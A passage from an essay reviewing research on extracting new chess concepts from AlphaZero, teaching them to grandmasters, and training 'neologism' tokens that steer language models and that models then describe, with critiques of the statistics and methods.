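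This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Some were probably useless, but a real concept could also fail because it takes more examples to learn, or because examples alone can't convey it. The filter therefore discards the concepts most likely to be alien. Even if people could learn every concept that passed, we would not know what share of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn.

The pupil is also a poor stand-in for a person. It has the same design as its teacher and has already played many games against itself, so it may pick up patterns that no person could. It may also fail to learn an idea that a grandmaster would grasp from two examples.

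### The filter for novelty

To decide where to look for new concepts, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They counted the independent directions that each set of activations spans, as a rough measure of how many concepts it contains.

| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
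| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions in layer 19 and 3% more in layer 23, although the input shows no such difference. The researchers searched for concepts in these two layers.

They then scored each concept by how much better AlphaZero's games account for it than human games do. They took the k main directions of each set of activations, rebuilt v as closely as possible from each, and subtracted one squared error from the other:

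novelty(v) = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8). If the only human direction is (1, 0), the error is 0.8² = 0.64. If AlphaZero's only direction is (0, 1), the error is 0.6² = 0.36, so the novelty is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A concept passed if its novelty was positive for every value of k tested. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

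The comparison favours AlphaZero from the start, because the vectors come from positions in its games. It also measures what people have played rather than what they understand. A grandmaster may know a slow, risky plan but avoid it because a simpler one is good enough against a human opponent.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world title, took part in the human study. Each worked on three or four concepts that no other participant saw. They first solved puzzles on their own, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept, so each grandmaster saw between 36 and 48 puzzles, counting the repeats. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together.

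In one prototype, White's queen and rook are ready to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would choose Rxh5, capturing with the rook to continue the attack. AlphaZero plays Qc1, which moves the queen away from the attack so that White can regroup on the other side of the board. The plan gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one AlphaZero found that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

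A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

### What the scores can show

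Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But that standard error is too small if each concept counts as one observation. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Since scores change by whole puzzles, an average gain of 0.85 then implies a standard error of at least 0.32. A simpler check leaves out the three unchanged scores. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. This is some evidence of a real improvement, but not strong evidence.

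Players could also improve for reasons other than learning the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player may have learned to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who already look for hidden ideas. The first grandmaster's rise from 0 to 5 fits either explanation. The final puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the researchers split the puzzles at random and had only four per concept in each phase.

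A control group would help separate these explanations. Some grandmasters could study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then take the same final test. The researchers made this comparison for the network pupils but not for the people. World champions are scarce, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept. With so few players, each could instead serve as their own control by taking the final test on both studied and unstudied concepts.

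*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing more directly whether someone has learned a machine concept, by having them predict its value on new examples. For the Qc1 concept, players would sort unfamiliar positions into those where it applies and those where it doesn't. Choosing AlphaZero's move is weaker evidence, because a player can choose the same move for a different reason.

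### New concepts or new combinations

For one concept, a grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In one of the puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster chose Be3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king. White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, though the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn on h6.

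Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are old ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues accept that the concepts often combine known ideas, but say the novelty is in where and how AlphaZero applies them. A label such as "provoked weakness AND queen sacrifice" would therefore be poor, because it leaves out when the combination works.

In a second puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers admit that what the two puzzles share isn't immediately clear. The vector may stand for one idea that people don't yet see, or for a mixture of tricks. If it is a mixture, the grandmaster may have learned one trick and missed the others. Two correct answers out of four are consistent with either explanation.

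### What people do with a machine's discovery

Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, used the term "ultra-strong" for a learning program that can teach people what it has learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) builds on this idea and proposes testing AI systems that do science by whether the scientists they teach can then solve problems they couldn't solve before. The grandmaster study is a small version of this test.

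There is also evidence from ordinary play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues that found human Go players improved in the years after AlphaGo as they broke away from traditional strategies. But players can adopt a program's moves without knowing the idea behind them, and Kim says they still can't generalise move 37.

For a discovery to last, people also have to pass it on. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that this requires a strategy that people can recognise as better, learn from one another and teach in turn. Its counterexample is AlphaFold, whose predictions have not yet given people new intuitions about proteins. A grandmaster who has learned a concept from a dozen puzzles can pass on the puzzles but has no name for the concept.

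### Giving a model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing such names, which they call neologisms. Some would convey human concepts to models, and others would convey machine concepts to people. A useful word is neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific, while "thing" is too general to be informative. Unlike page-long descriptions, words can also be combined, as in "houseboat".

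To teach a language model a new word, the researchers add a token, put it in prompts and train only its embedding, the vector that the model turns the token into. The rest of the model stays frozen, so its answers to prompts without the word don't change. Each training example consists of a prompt x containing the word, a preferred answer y⁺ that shows the concept and a rejected answer y⁻ that doesn't. A follow-up study used the loss

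L = −log σ(β(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))) − log σ(β r(y⁺))

where r(y) is how much the new word has raised the log-probability of answer y compared with the original model, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The first term rewards the word for favouring the preferred answer over the rejected one. The second rewards it for making the preferred answer more likely in absolute terms.

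In their first experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Google's Gemma model for answers of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. With ordinary instructions, its answers to the test questions never met the limits. When a trained word replaced "ensure" in the instruction, many did.

The second experiment was about variety. The researchers trained a new word on a series of different answers that a stronger model gave to the same question, with each answer preferred over the one before it. They had Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it found the number only about 20% of the time even with 100 tries. With the word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and it succeeded far more often.

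Length and variety are human concepts that already have names, but a third experiment created a word for the model's own standard. Gemma scored its own answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the word, "good" with a subscript M, to produce the answers Gemma scored highest. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this sense, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. This fits its scoring, since refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. People can therefore learn something about a machine's standard by using the word and reading the results. The effect was modest, with "extremely good" answers averaging 3.8 and "extremely not good" ones 3.2. A comparison with the ordinary word "good" would show how much the new word adds.

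### Models describe their new words

In the follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a small Gemma model what its new words meant. The model had learned the words only from questions and answers, never from definitions. One word had been trained to produce wrong answers, and the model wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

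To check these descriptions, the researchers put each one into the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples this closed. A score above 100% means the answers went further than the examples. A stronger model wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each word.

| What the word was trained to produce | New word | Long description | First synonym |
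|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words, which weakens the case that new words are necessary. But the researchers had themselves specified all seven concepts in plain English, so a good description was bound to exist, and the table provides little evidence about concepts that people lack.

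A high score doesn't make a description accurate either. The description for wrong answers is an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, to misspell things and perhaps to refuse. It scores 127% because it produces even worse answers than the training examples, although gibberish is different from a mistaken answer. The description also may not reflect an inner meaning. The model answered the questions with the new word in the prompt, so its summary may partly describe how those answers looked. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word that produces "like".

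Some of the synonyms also seem to describe a new word's starting point more than what was learned in training. Training has to start from an existing embedding. The "like" word started from the embedding of "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The short-answer word started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

Gemma suggested the odd synonym "lack" for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers, and it passed the test. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, the median fell from 37 to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models in ways people wouldn't expect. But a strange word from a model can still stand for a familiar concept, in this case brevity.

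*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) reports that Mistral 7B described a new word for child-friendly answers with nonexistent words such as "Poornessily". The researchers suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word itself, which the model had seldom seen in an answer.

### Steering without understanding

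A new word may work well on a model without teaching people the concept it stands for. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for answers that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer, a property that people would find hard to spot. With the word, 67% of Gemma's answers had this property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Anyone can now use the word to ask for such answers without learning what makes an answer probable. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) go further by removing the word they train before anyone uses the model, so that users can't call up the unwanted behaviour it stands for.

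Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They expect new words to help with concepts just beyond what people already know, as AlphaZero's chess concepts were for the grandmasters. That expectation does not cover the alien features, which a word would only let people refer to.

Plain instructions can also steer a model as well as a new word. Park and colleagues compared their trained words with the instructions they had used to write the training examples. For short answers, the word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For child-friendly answers, the instruction did better, with 85.7% against 69.2%. Using the two words together lowered the child-friendly score to 23.4%, which is evidence against the claim that new words combine like ordinary ones. Hewitt and colleagues had more success when they trained several words together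 on examples that combined them. For answers meant to be short, number-filled and probable, the words got a combined score of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for examples in the prompt.

If no description fits a unit, a labeller could train a new word that makes the model prefer answers that activate the unit strongly over answers that don't. With that word, the model could produce as many examples as needed, but the examples would also reflect any other difference between the two sets of answers, such as length. One group of people could study these examples while another studied ordinary answers, and both could then predict which new texts activate the unit. If the first group did better, they would have learned something about the unit, even if they couldn't say what.
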